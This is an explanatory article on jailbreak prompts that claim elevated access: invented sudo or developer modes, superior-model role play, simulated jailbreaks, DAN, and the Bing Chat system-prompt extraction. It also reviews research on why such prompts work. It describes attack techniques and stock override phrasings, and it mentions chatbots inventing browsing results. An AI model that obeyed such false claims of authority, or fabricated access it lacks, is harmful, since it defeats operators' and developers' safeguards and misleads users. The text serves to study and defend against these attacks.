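# Jailbreak prompts that claim elevated access: fake sudo modes, claimed superior models and simulated jailbreaking

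## How a chatbot is restricted, and what "privilege" means for it

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a chatbot give an answer that its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. Some jailbreak prompts rely on a claim about access. The user says that an administrator mode is on, invokes a more powerful or less restricted model, or tells the chatbot to act as if someone had already jailbroken it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, sorted prompts that people had shared online and grouped these three kinds as "privilege escalation", a computer security term for gaining rights that a system never granted. Whether a privilege-escalation prompt can achieve anything depends on where a chatbot's restrictions are implemented and on what "privilege" can mean for a program that takes in text and produces more text.

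### Where the limits come from

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the model further on conversations so that it responds as an assistant. One stage of this training, called safety training, teaches it to refuse certain requests, in whole or in part. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, the assistant declines to reproduce a whole children's book and offers a summary instead.

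OpenAI separates hard rules from defaults. The chatbot drops a default when someone asks, so a user who wants it to mock him can have that. Neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override a hard rule, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and most hard rules are prohibitions that concern catastrophic risk, physical harm or breaches of law. These rules describe intended behaviour, and a model follows them only as far as its training has taught it to. OpenAI writes its rules up to about three months ahead of what its models do, and it acknowledges that training can lag behind a new rule, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation.

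The second source of limits is the system prompt, a set of plain-language instructions that the operator of a chatbot places above the user's messages. *Prompt Governance* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to avoid content about real public figures, under which the model should refuse to write a homework essay on Taylor Swift. In the paper's account, the company that made the model sets baseline rules, the business that builds an application adds its own, and the end user may store personal preferences, which rank lowest. These parties do not fully see one another's text, and most model providers keep their system prompts confidential, so a user who declares a restriction lifted is often guessing at what it says. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers, found contradictory claims about what system-level instructions can achieve, and concluded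 that the evidence does not consistently support treating them as a stable control.

Other limits lie outside the chatbot's model. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens what users send or what the chatbot writes, and can block either. It can misjudge a text, but the chatbot does not switch it off by accepting a user's claim. The company also controls the user's account. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the usage policies cover misuse of information from a model, and such misuse may lead to action against the user's account. OpenAI also uses automated monitoring to look for possible violations and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

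### Privilege in an operating system

In an operating system, privilege is the authority to perform actions that affect security, such as creating user accounts or installing software. Most accounts have little of it. On Unix-like systems, such as Linux and macOS, an account called the superuser, or root, can do almost anything, including serious damage. Any account with the user ID zero is the superuser, whatever its name.

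Sudo is a command that lets a permitted user run a program with another account's rights, by default those of root. Robert Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote it around 1980 at the State University of New York at Buffalo. A person types "sudo" in front of another command, which runs only if a check shows that the person is permitted to run it. According to the manual published by Debian, a Linux distribution, sudo uses the person's real user ID to query a security policy, which by default is a file listing who may run what. The real ID belongs to whoever started the program. It can differ from the effective ID, the identity under which the program is running, and the distinction matters because sudo itself runs with root's rights.

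The policy may then require a password. According to an older Debian manual page, this is the user's own password by default, not root's, so the check establishes who is at the keyboard. If a user who is not in the policy file tries the command, sudo refuses to run it and sends mail to the system's administrators.

Software privilege escalation exploits a flaw in a check of this kind. In *CVE-2025-32463*, a notice to a security mailing list, Miller (2025) disclosed such a flaw in sudo, which he maintains. In versions 1.9.14 to 1.9.17, an attacker who was not listed in the policy file could misuse one of the program's options to run any command as root. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, in *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility*, warned of reports that attackers were already using the flaw and urged administrators to update immediately. Attackers did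 not have to convince anyone that they were administrators, because a mistake in the code let the command through and the computer actually ran it with root's rights. Programmers can correct such a mistake because it is in a specific place in the code.

Liu and colleagues trace the word "jailbreak" to this setting, where hackers take a system apart and exploit its vulnerabilities to escalate their privileges. Chatbot jailbreaks also aim to get past the maker's restrictions, but they mostly work differently because of the form in which a model receives its instructions.

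### One sequence of text, with labels

Although a chat window shows separate messages, the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Before each reply, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and marks each piece with a message role, a label for its source. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that these labels are special tokens in a chat template, the fixed conversation format that developers use in training. In the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks the roles as follows, below a set of "root" rules that no message can override.

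| Message role | Who supplies the text | Authority of its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Above developers and users |
| Developer | The business or programmer building on the model | Below system, above users |
| User | The person chatting | Below developers |
| Assistant | The model, in its earlier replies | None |
| Tool | A program the model has called, such as a web search | None, unless a higher instruction grants it |

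In this scheme, what an operator calls its system prompt is labelled "developer". OpenAI (2024) noted in the first edition that the developer role was formerly called "system".

Both editions note that the application sets the role from outside and the model does not generate it. Software enforces this part of a chatbot's privilege. A person typing into an ordinary chat window cannot choose the role, so whatever they write is marked as user text. Zhang and colleagues define the privilege of an instruction as its level of authority over the model's behaviour, based on how much the system's designer trusts the source. Under current practice, every instruction in a message has the same rank as the message, so a user message about administrators still has the rank of a user message.

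A chatbot does not enforce role labels the way sudo enforces permissions. Sudo checks the user's identity against a list, then either runs the command or refuses it. A chat model processes the label together with the user's words, and no step in that calculation checks permission. Developers train models to follow the higher role when instructions conflict, a rule known as the instruction hierarchy, but the model learns this only as a tendency.

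The tendency can fail even when nobody is attacking it. Zhang and colleagues gave models 853 tasks containing undisguised conflicts between instructions. Each instruction had an explicit privilege tag, with up to 12 levels in a task. The best models completed fewer than half of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.4 managed roughly 40%. The test is much harder than an ordinary chat with two or three ranks, and missing a single binding instruction failed the whole task, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would disobey its system prompt. But the results show that a model can be given the correct ranking and still not apply it, whereas sudo could fail this way only because of a bug.

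A typed claim of authority is even weaker than a tag because it comes with no proof. The sentence "I am the administrator" reads the same whether or not it is true, and the model has no list of administrators to check unless the software supplies one. Companies that give some customers wider access verify them outside the conversation and record the result on their accounts.

### What happens when a user types that administrator mode is on

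Suppose a recipe website runs a chatbot whose system prompt restricts it to cooking. A visitor asks which country won the 1998 football World Cup, and the chatbot offers help with dinner instead. The visitor then writes that administrator mode is on and repeats the question.

The website's server attaches the user label to this message, as it did to the previous one. It doesn't check for permission, because it has no code for an administrator mode. The visitor's account has the same rights as before, and the server puts the same system prompt at the start of the text. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, are also unchanged. If a safeguard classifier screens the traffic, it continues to do so, and the only change in the whole system is a longer conversation.

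But the model computes its reply from the conversation, so the reply may differ. The model may offer a recipe again, or it may answer "France". It may also announce that administrator mode is now active, but this would not be evidence that such a mode exists, since the model cannot see the server's settings and produces the announcement the same way it produces any other text. On a Unix machine, sudo refuses an unlisted user however well the request is worded. A visitor to the chatbot has only wording to work with, but it might be enough to get around the restriction.

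A visitor who does get the answer has obtained different text but no new rights. He still cannot edit the system prompt or read other visitors' conversations. The risk is greater when an operator has connected the model to tools that act in the world. OpenAI gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that is authorised to offer deals from a catalogue. A user orders it to forget its instructions and sell him a car for one dollar. The chatbot should decline. If it agreed and the dealer's software honoured the deal, the user's words would have a real effect through rights the dealer had already given the chatbot.

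Under OpenAI's design, no message of any rank can lift the most serious prohibitions, even if its label is genuine. In another of the company's examples, a system message, which has the highest role in the conversation, declares a special safety-testing mode and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. A user then asks for something that a root rule forbids, and the model should still refuse. OpenAI acknowledges that models without such restrictions are useful for safety testing, but it does not want its public models to break root rules because a message told them to.

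### Jailbreaking, prompt injection and the counting of successes

In the recipe example, the person typing wanted the limits gone, which makes it a jailbreak. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model handles on a user's behalf. Zhang and colleagues describe the difference in terms of rank: a jailbreak is an attempt to override the instruction to be safe with a user's instruction, while prompt injection is an attempt to override the user's instruction with text from a tool. In one of OpenAI's examples of prompt injection, a user sends the assistant to a company wiki for new security procedures, but an attacker has added directions to the page to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The user, who wants neither change, is the victim. The assistant should point out the suspicious steps and ask before it does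 anything.

False authority can enter by either route, since the altered wiki page also uses the authority of an IT department. The two terms have shifted in meaning, which can confuse readers of older research. Liu and colleagues described jailbreaking as a process that uses prompt injection, so the two overlap in their usage. They also used "jailbreak prompt" for a reusable template into which a user inserts a forbidden question.

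Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak prompt works as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got past the model's limits. This rate depends heavily on how a study defines success. Liu and colleagues read the replies themselves and judged whether each one contained what the usage policy prohibited. By that standard, an attempt would fail if the chatbot declared administrator mode active but then declined to answer the question. A looser test that looked only for compliant phrases might count the same reply as a success.

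The unit of counting also matters, because a model can answer the same prompt differently between runs. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 30%. A researcher might instead try each question five times and count it as answered if any try succeeds. If each try independently has a 30% chance of success, the expected rate for the same model is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

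## The three kinds of claim and where they came from

The three kinds of privilege-escalation prompt are sudo mode, superior model and simulated jailbreak. People were posting such prompts within days of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and researchers' names for them come largely from an online guide that collected those posts.

### Sudo-mode prompts

In a sudo-mode prompt, the user claims to be switching on a mode with fewer restrictions that the developer built, so the claimed authority is the developer's. The chatbot is supposedly still the same model, with its ordinary rules suspended while the mode is active. The user often asks the chatbot to confirm the switch before asking the forbidden question.

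"Filter Improvement Mode", one of the earliest variants, appears in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a collection of methods that people had found by the end of the chatbot's first day. In this invented mode, the model was supposed to answer questions on forbidden topics directly instead of objecting. The name implied that answering would help the developer improve its filter.

A few days later, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* reported one person's informal trials of several methods in circulation, using a question about hot-wiring a car. Telling ChatGPT to change modes had worked on 4 December. By the next day, ChatGPT replied that it had only its default mode, but it still changed modes when given the longer Filter Improvement Mode prompt. The author suspected that OpenAI had partly patched the weakness. The author also guessed that the longer text either made the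 model more willing or confused a filter, but labelled this wild speculation.

The "kernel mode" variant borrows from operating systems, where the kernel has full control of the machine and ordinary programs run with restricted rights in "user mode". A Twitter user called samczsun told ChatGPT that language models have the same two modes, described a model in kernel mode as conscious and unrestricted, and ordered ChatGPT to switch to that mode. ChatGPT then declared itself alive and free. Schulhoff reproduces the exchange, which includes no forbidden question, in *Authorized User*, a page of the online guide Learn Prompting.

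Schulhoff lists a terminal variant beside these. Jonas Degrave asked ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal, a window for typing commands to a computer, and then entered a command that opens a web page. ChatGPT printed a plausible careers page for the AI company DeepMind. Schulhoff describes this as a way around the model's restrictions on internet access, but ChatGPT had no internet connection at the time and made the page up. A reader's comment on *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* says that when users told ChatGPT browsing was enabled, it likewise stopped saying it was offline and invented the results.

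### Superior-model prompts

Superior-model prompts come in two versions, depending on who plays the stronger model. In a prompt that Alice Maz posted in 2022, the user plays it. She introduced herself as GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and addressed ChatGPT as the less advanced GPT-3. Her character was also better "aligned", meaning its aims matched human interests more closely. Its job was to stop dangerous AIs, and it needed help working out what such an AI might plan.

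Here the user claims authority as a wiser machine with a protective mission. The prompt leaves the existing rules unchanged, conceding that the chatbot would normally refuse but arguing that this case deserves an exception. The chatbot then has to continue a sentence that the user has begun. In the exchange that Schulhoff reproduces, ChatGPT continued it with a very general plan.

In the other version, the chatbot itself plays the stronger model. The user describes an AI with more power or fewer rules and tells the chatbot to answer as that AI would. Nobody needs to hold any authority, because the imagined model is by definition unrestricted. The chatbot is supposedly now a different speaker, and it is expected to stay in character when the user asks the forbidden question.

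In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) distinguish three variants of this second version. In "Superior Mode", the chatbot simulates itself with enhanced privilege. In "Opposite Mode", it simulates a model that behaves contrary to its normal self, and in "Alternate Model", it imitates a different, fictional AI. Only Superior Mode includes a claim of privilege by definition, but a user can easily add one to the other two.

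Researchers use the same name for both versions, which can mislead. Liu and colleagues define the superior-model pattern as a prompt that "leverages superior model outputs" to exploit ChatGPT's behaviour. This definition fits a chatbot playing the stronger model better than it fits Maz's prompt, yet they took their starting categories from a guide that gives her prompt as the example. A success rate for "superior model" prompts therefore may not apply to prompts like hers.

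### Simulated-jailbreak prompts

A user who says that the chatbot has already been jailbroken does not have to name anyone with authority. The claim implies that someone, perhaps the user, has removed the restrictions, and that the chatbot only has to carry on as a jailbroken model would. Unlike a sudo-mode claim, which implies that the developer approved the mode, this claim describes something the developer would have opposed.

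Some of these prompts tell the model that it has been jailbroken or freed from its constraints and should therefore comply, a variant described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025). Others ask the model to act out a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues' definition, a prompt that "simulates jailbreaking process", suggests this second variant.

Simulated jailbreaking is the least documented of the three kinds. Learn Prompting's main page on the subject, Schulhoff's *Jailbreaking*, credits the superior-model and kernel-mode examples to the people who posted them and explains why each might work. Its "Simulate Jailbreaking" section has only an exercise in modifying a sample prompt to work on text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model.

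### From social media posts to a taxonomy

Most of the examples on the *Jailbreaking* page come from 2022 Twitter posts, according to its footnotes. Schulhoff put the superior-model and sudo-mode prompts under "Authorized User" because in both the user appears to outrank the chatbot's moderation instructions. According to a note on the page about ChatGPT as of 4 February 2023, older versions had been more susceptible to the page's methods, and future versions might resist them better.

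At about the same time, Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website for jailbreak prompts. He gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own, according to Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Visitors could submit prompts, try other people's, and vote on how well they worked. OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it could ban people who persistently violated its policies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that OpenAI was considering a programme to pay people who found weak spots.

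Liu and colleagues took 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, collected between 11 February and 27 April 2023, and used eight patterns from the Learn Prompting page as their initial categories. Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, met to resolve their differences, then revised the categories and reclassified the prompts until they agreed on ten patterns. The names of seven patterns appear as headings on the 2024 version of the Learn Prompting page. The other three patterns cover prompts that ask the model to continue a text, run a program or translate a passage.

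The researchers' own contribution was to move "Simulate Jailbreaking" into a group with the two "Authorized User" patterns and label all three privilege escalation. They say these prompts are meant to break the restrictions themselves so that the user can then ask anything, whereas other jailbreak prompts work around the restrictions to get a particular question answered.

The three kinds were on a list before the researchers sorted any prompts, and the list contained what one guide's author had thought worth collecting in the first weeks of ChatGPT. The sample came from a site where users promoted the prompts that seemed to work. The categories are therefore a good record of what enthusiasts were sharing in early 2023, but they do not establish that the three kinds affect a model in three different ways.

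### Claims of developer status on Bing Chat

Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. Within two days, two students had obtained its system prompt. The sequence of events in Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) supports a narrower conclusion than the common explanation, which credits a false claim of authority.

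Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student who was not involved in the taxonomy, obtained the text first. He told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and write out the beginning of the document, and he claimed no special status. The next day Marvin von Hagen, another student, posed as an OpenAI developer and got the rules too. They matched Liu's word for word, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks*. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that Liu's text was genuine.

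Early users did claim developer status, and at least one of them, von Hagen, received real confidential text after doing so. But Liu had already obtained the same text without the claim, and nobody repeated von Hagen's request without it, so it is unclear how much the false identity contributed.

The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* reported that Liu also made the chatbot act as if it were in a "developer override mode". The chatbot then produced further details, including possible output formats. The Decoder described this as access to the backend, the system behind the chat window, but Liu received only more text in the chat. The Decoder warned that the information might be outdated or invented, and the confirmation that Ars Technica reports concerned the system prompt, not these extra details.

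Von Hagen's approach also fits awkwardly into the three kinds, because he made a claim about who he was without announcing a mode or a different model. Liu and colleagues have no pattern for claims of identity alone. Giarrusso and colleagues count claims to an administrative role as privilege escalation, which puts von Hagen's prompt closest to the sudo-mode kind.

### "Developer Mode" and "Godmode"

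The best-known sudo-mode prompt of 2023 asked for "Developer Mode". Digital Trends' *How to jailbreak ChatGPT* credited the prompt to a Reddit user and told readers that ChatGPT had no such mode. The prompt's author had invented a detailed history in which OpenAI introduced the mode in 2022 to test the model for bias and help develop content filters. According to this history, ChatGPT would not know about the mode because its training data ended in 2021.

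According to the same story, OpenAI withdrew the mode in 2023. The prompt therefore asked ChatGPT to pretend to be a version of itself that still had Developer Mode, rather than claiming that the mode was available. The chatbot was to answer every message twice, once normally and once in the mode, and to make up an answer whenever it did not know one. Digital Trends warned that this last instruction might make the replies even less accurate than usual.

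A year later, in 2024, a hacker known as Pliny the Prompter shared "Godmode", a custom GPT built on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most powerful model. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users build by writing standing instructions, and other people can then use them. Journalists at Futurism tried Godmode and received help with making an illegal drug and hot-wiring a car, according to the technology site BGR. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* reported that it stayed online for only a few hours. OpenAI told Futurism that it had acted because its policies had been violated.

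The name comes from video games, where a god mode makes the player invincible, and it sounds like a sudo-mode claim. But BGR does not describe what the builder's instructions claimed, so the episode is poor evidence that a claim of authority made the jailbreak succeed. The builder had one advantage over somebody typing into a chat window, since a custom GPT carries its builder's instructions into every conversation. OpenAI could also stop the jailbreak easily by removing the custom GPT from its servers, whereas it cannot withdraw a prompt that people have already copied from a forum.

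### Three ways to classify the same claims

Later researchers grouped these prompts differently. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreak prompts from Jailbreak Chat, Reddit, Discord and other sources, and sorted them into five categories with ten patterns. In their scheme, a prompt that tells a chatbot to raise its privileges belongs to Superior Mode, a pattern in the "Virtual AI Simulation" category, because the chatbot has to simulate an AI that has those privileges. Privilege escalation has no category of its own. "Virtual AI Simulation" holds 218 of the 448 prompts.

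Giarrusso and colleagues developed a scheme of seven families from earlier taxonomies and from an exercise in which 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva, an Italian language model. They kept privilege escalation as a family but moved Superior Mode out of it, into a family for impersonation and fiction. They replaced it with "typographical authority", which covers requests in capital letters or with other visual signs of command.

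| What the user does | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares an administrator or developer mode | Privilege escalation | Virtual AI simulation | Privilege escalation |
| Casts the chatbot as a more privileged model | Privilege escalation | Virtual AI simulation | Impersonation and fiction |
| Says the chatbot is already jailbroken | Privilege escalation | No separate pattern | Privilege escalation |
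| Writes in capitals to suggest command | No separate pattern | No separate pattern | Privilege escalation |

Including capitals stretches the idea of privilege, because a person who types in capitals may sound commanding but has not claimed any access. Giarrusso and colleagues are stricter about authority. They place a user who cites an expert to support a request in their "persuasion" family, since citing an expert is not a claim to change the chatbot's settings.

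The choice of boundary affects how common these prompts appear. In the Italian exercise, privilege escalation featured in 100 of 1,364 conversations. The students combined role play with other techniques 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the role was another AI. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, any of the 240 that involved a superior model would also have counted as privilege escalation.

Each scheme can still be applied consistently. Two coders using Yu and colleagues' categories reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from chance. This agreement does not settle whether a claim of privilege is a separate technique or a kind of role play.

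### "Do Anything Now" and the boundary with pretending

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is the most famous case and the hardest to fit into one of these three kinds. The name refers both to a character that users asked ChatGPT to play and to the family of prompts that describe the character. Liu and colleagues list four versions, numbered from 5.0 to 9.0, with creation dates between 25 February and 6 March 2023. Three of the four have the same date, so these may be the dates when somebody uploaded them to Jailbreak Chat.

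The version on the Learn Prompting page combines several techniques. It gives the character a name and a personality, which makes it a pretending prompt. Like a simulated-jailbreak prompt, it also claims that the user has freed the character from OpenAI's restrictions, and it tells ChatGPT to confirm that the jailbreak has succeeded. Its typed commands for turning the character on and off resemble the switch in a sudo-mode prompt.

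Like Developer Mode, the DAN prompt told ChatGPT to give two answers to each question and to invent facts where necessary. Its example of a good answer names Brazil as the winner of the 2022 World Cup, which Argentina won. A reply in DAN's voice could therefore ignore the rules and still be useless as information.

Schulhoff listed DAN under its own heading. Giarrusso and colleagues describe it as a mixture of fictional framing and conflicting goals, and do not class it as privilege escalation. Digital Trends treated Developer Mode as the latest DAN prompt, but Liu and colleagues used a short Developer Mode prompt as their example of privilege escalation. The names are a poor guide to classifying these prompts. When Yu and colleagues renamed the AI character in one highly effective prompt, its success barely changed, and they observed that many DAN-type prompts differ only in the name of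 the fictional model.

A pretending prompt asks the chatbot to portray someone who would answer, while a privilege-escalation prompt tells it that it may answer, but adding the word "simulate" can turn one into the other. Liu and colleagues classed only one of the privilege-escalation prompts among their 78 as free of pretending. This was the short Developer Mode prompt, and even it asks ChatGPT to simulate the mode.

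DAN fits best in both groups, because its character is a role and the story of how the character was freed is a claim about access. When a chatbot answers such a prompt, we cannot tell from the answer alone whether the role, the claim or the combination overcame the refusal. To find out, researchers would have to test versions of the same prompt with one element removed at a time.

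## Why a false claim of access can change a model's answer

A false claim of access can change a chatbot's answer even though it changes nothing in the software. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true. Training to follow instructions may conflict with training to refuse. The model may give message roles too little weight, or it may defer to signs of authority because people do so in the text it learned from. Most of the effect may also come from the role play and orders not to refuse that usually accompany the claim, rather than from the claim itself. Most experiments on these explanations tested related cases, such as conflicts over formatting, so their results don't apply directly to a user who declares an administrator mode.

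### Competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two ways that safety training can fail. The first, "competing objectives", arises because a chatbot is trained to predict text, to follow instructions and to avoid certain behaviour. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak prompt can create a conflict by making a refusal unlikely as a continuation of the text or contrary to an instruction. In the second, "mismatched generalization", a request takes a form that the model understands but that its safety training never covered. A prompt that invents a new mode might exploit both failures.

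Their clearest test used a prompt that forbids the usual ways of refusing and makes no claim about access. They explain its effect in two steps. First, the model follows the rules because they look harmless, which makes the words that normally open a refusal less likely. Second, once the model starts to answer, its training in text prediction strongly favours continuing, because writers seldom begin to answer a question and then abruptly decline.

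The researchers took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's adversarial testing and judged the replies by hand, counting any on-topic answer as a success. GPT-4 answered one of the 32 plain requests (3%). With the ban on refusing, it answered 25%, and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 went from none to 16%. When the researchers inverted the rules to encourage apologies and the like, neither model answered any requests. The effect therefore depended on the content of the rules, not the mere presence of extra instructions. In a related test, GPT-4 answered 22% of requests when told to begin with a compliant opening and 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. The percentages are rough because there were so few requests, but in every comparison the models answered more often when the instructions favored compliance.

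A jailbreak can therefore work without any claim of special access, but the same mechanism suggests how such a claim could help. These prompts often ask the chatbot to confirm that it is in a sudo mode, and once it has done so, a refusal would not fit what it has already written. This is an inference, since Wei and colleagues did not test a confirmation separately.

Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the formula that developers optimise in training. They use the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method they describe as the basis for GPT-4's. The formula rewards replies that people prefer, but it also penalises the model for drifting too far from the original text predictor and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Training therefore trades safety against the other two terms even when it works as intended. They conclude that making models larger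 will not remove the conflict.

They had no access to the inside of GPT-4 or Claude and describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called competing objectives part of a "prominent hypothesis" and said that why safeguards fail was not sufficiently understood.

### How much the message role counts

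If models gave system prompts firm priority over user messages, a user's claim that a special mode is on would be unlikely to override an operator's restriction. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well six models from 2024 followed this priority. The study combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory formatting instructions. Each instruction in a pair took a turn as the one with priority, which gave 1,200 conflicts.

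In one conflict, the system prompt requires at least ten sentences, while the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. A post of 12 sentences follows the system prompt, one of four follows the user, and one of seven follows neither. The main measure is the share of all replies that follow only the instruction with priority. The researchers also swapped the two instructions so that they would not mistake a tendency to write long posts for obedience.

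The models followed a single formatting instruction 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When another instruction conflicted with the system prompt, they followed the system prompt in only 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, averaged over several ways of wording and arranging the prompts. Qwen-7B, a small open model, scored lowest, and GPT-4o mini scored highest, slightly above the larger GPT-4o. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model must always follow the instruction helped in most cases, but the best result was only 63.8%.

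These conflicts were about formatting, and Geng and colleagues state that they did not evaluate safety rules. Safety training affects every conversation, whatever the system prompt contains, but models get no comparable training to prefer ten sentences over five, so a model that lets a user shorten a blog post may still refuse to help with a weapon. The results are more relevant to restrictions that exist only in the system prompt, such as one that limits a recipe website's chatbot to cooking.

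The users in this experiment also made no claim of access. They asked for something different from what the operator had instructed, and often got it. Weak roles can explain why a user's message sometimes overrides an operator's instruction, but not why adding a false claim would make that more likely.

One of Wei and colleagues' tests suggests that a message's role can affect a model's answer more when safety is at stake. They gave GPT-4 the same prompt, which described an unscrupulous character, first as a user message and then as the system prompt. GPT-4 answered none of the 32 harmful requests when the prompt was a user message, but 53% of them when it was the system prompt.

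However, moving text into the system prompt changes its position as well as its role. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried to separate these effects in 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and varied its position, its message role, and whether a line of text named its source.

The position of two conflicting instructions strongly affected which one the models followed. When both were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the range was only 23% to 63%. Every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most conflicts with an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which the company trained to rank developer messages above user messages, followed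 the operator's instruction in most of the conflicts in which they acted.

Laddha and colleagues then put the operator's instruction in an ordinary user message, keeping it at the start with a line naming it as the operator's. In tasks about which tool to call or which file to write, models followed the instruction less often when it was in the genuine system or developer message than when it was in the user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with step-by-step reasoning on or off.

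The study shows that some current models give a genuine role no reliable advantage over a user message that merely names the operator as its source. A user who claims to be an administrator relies on the same confusion. The study cannot show how much, if at all, forged labels persuade models, because both versions carried the same label and differed only in role. The conflicts it tested also concerned routine choices by software agents.

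### Deference to signs of authority

A language model learns from human writing, in which employees generally do what their managers ask and readers trust a scientific journal more than a blog. Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn these patterns before developers train them on message roles, and that the earlier learning may have a stronger effect.

One experiment put two conflicting formatting instructions in a single user message and attributed them to sources of different standing. One version used a chief executive and an intern, another a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, and a third a majority of experts and a minority. Among replies that followed exactly one of the two instructions, the score is the share that followed the one with priority. If 20 replies out of 100 follow the instruction with priority, 60 follow the other and 20 follow neither, the score is 20 ÷ 80,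 or 25%.

| Model | System prompt over user | Chief executive over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

All three models scored higher on every social comparison than on the system prompt. Geng and colleagues conclude that familiar social hierarchies influence models more than message roles do, though they call the evidence preliminary.

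The table supports a weaker version of that conclusion. The researchers swapped both the order of the two instructions and which one came from the higher-ranking source, so a model that ignored job titles would score about 50%. GPT-4o mini is well above that mark. Qwen-7B is barely above it for the chief executive, and Claude is below it for both the chief executive and the journal, which is hard to call deference. The comparison with the first column is also uneven, because the system prompt and the user's request were in separate messages while the social instructions shared one. Laddha and colleagues found that this difference alone can change which instruction a model follows.

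Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, ran the same social comparisons on two Llama models and one Qwen model. Across 18 settings, the models followed the higher-status instruction in 31% to 61% of replies, and in more than half of replies in only eight settings. These are shares of all replies, including any that satisfied neither instruction, so a model indifferent to status could score below 50%. Even allowing for that, the effect of authority appears to vary across models and situations.

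Some evidence from inside the models fits the suggestion that a model may detect a conflict between roles without reliably resolving it. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal numbers. Conflicts between system and user produced a different internal pattern from conflicts between social sources. The internal signal was stronger for system–user conflicts, but the models resolved only the social ones consistently.

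A 2026 study by Kumar and Chopra, summarised by Laddha and colleagues, offers a closer parallel to a false claim of access. The researchers showed models a note, presented as coming from a verified source, that backed a wrong answer to a trivia question. In seven of the eight models tested, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The models could not check the source, just as a chatbot cannot check whether a user is an administrator. However, accepting a factual correction is often sensible, and developers do not train models to resist corrections as they train them to resist harmful requests.

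None of these experiments had a user claim rank to obtain something forbidden. Deference plausibly still helps privilege-escalation prompts succeed, particularly when the user poses as a developer. It explains much less about the success of simulated-jailbreak prompts, which need not mention anyone with authority.

### Role play and the ban on refusing

Besides claiming access, privilege-escalation prompts usually give the model a character to play, rules about the form of its answer, and an order never to refuse. The most direct evidence about these additions comes from an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part at a time and measure how the results change.

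Yu and colleagues identified four prompts that worked across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 and across many kinds of harmful question. They ran the ablation on the most successful one, which instructs the chatbot to play an amoral character, never refuse and answer in detail. They shortened or removed each of these instructions and changed the characters' names, then compared the results on requests for misinformation.

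Removing the emphasis on the character's lack of ethics cut the success rate by almost half, and so did removing the ban on refusing. Shortening either passage instead of removing it preserved more of the effect. Removing the request for detail made the worst answers less harmful but had little effect on whether the chatbot answered. Renaming the characters mattered much less. Renaming the character who asks the questions had slightly more effect than renaming the AI, perhaps because the questioner's original name belongs to a historical figure known for ruthlessness.

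The reduction by half agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that a ban on refusing works even by itself. But Yu and colleagues counted every reply that was not an outright refusal as a success, even if it contained no useful information. They also tested just one prompt, on a type of question where jailbreak prompts generally worked relatively well.

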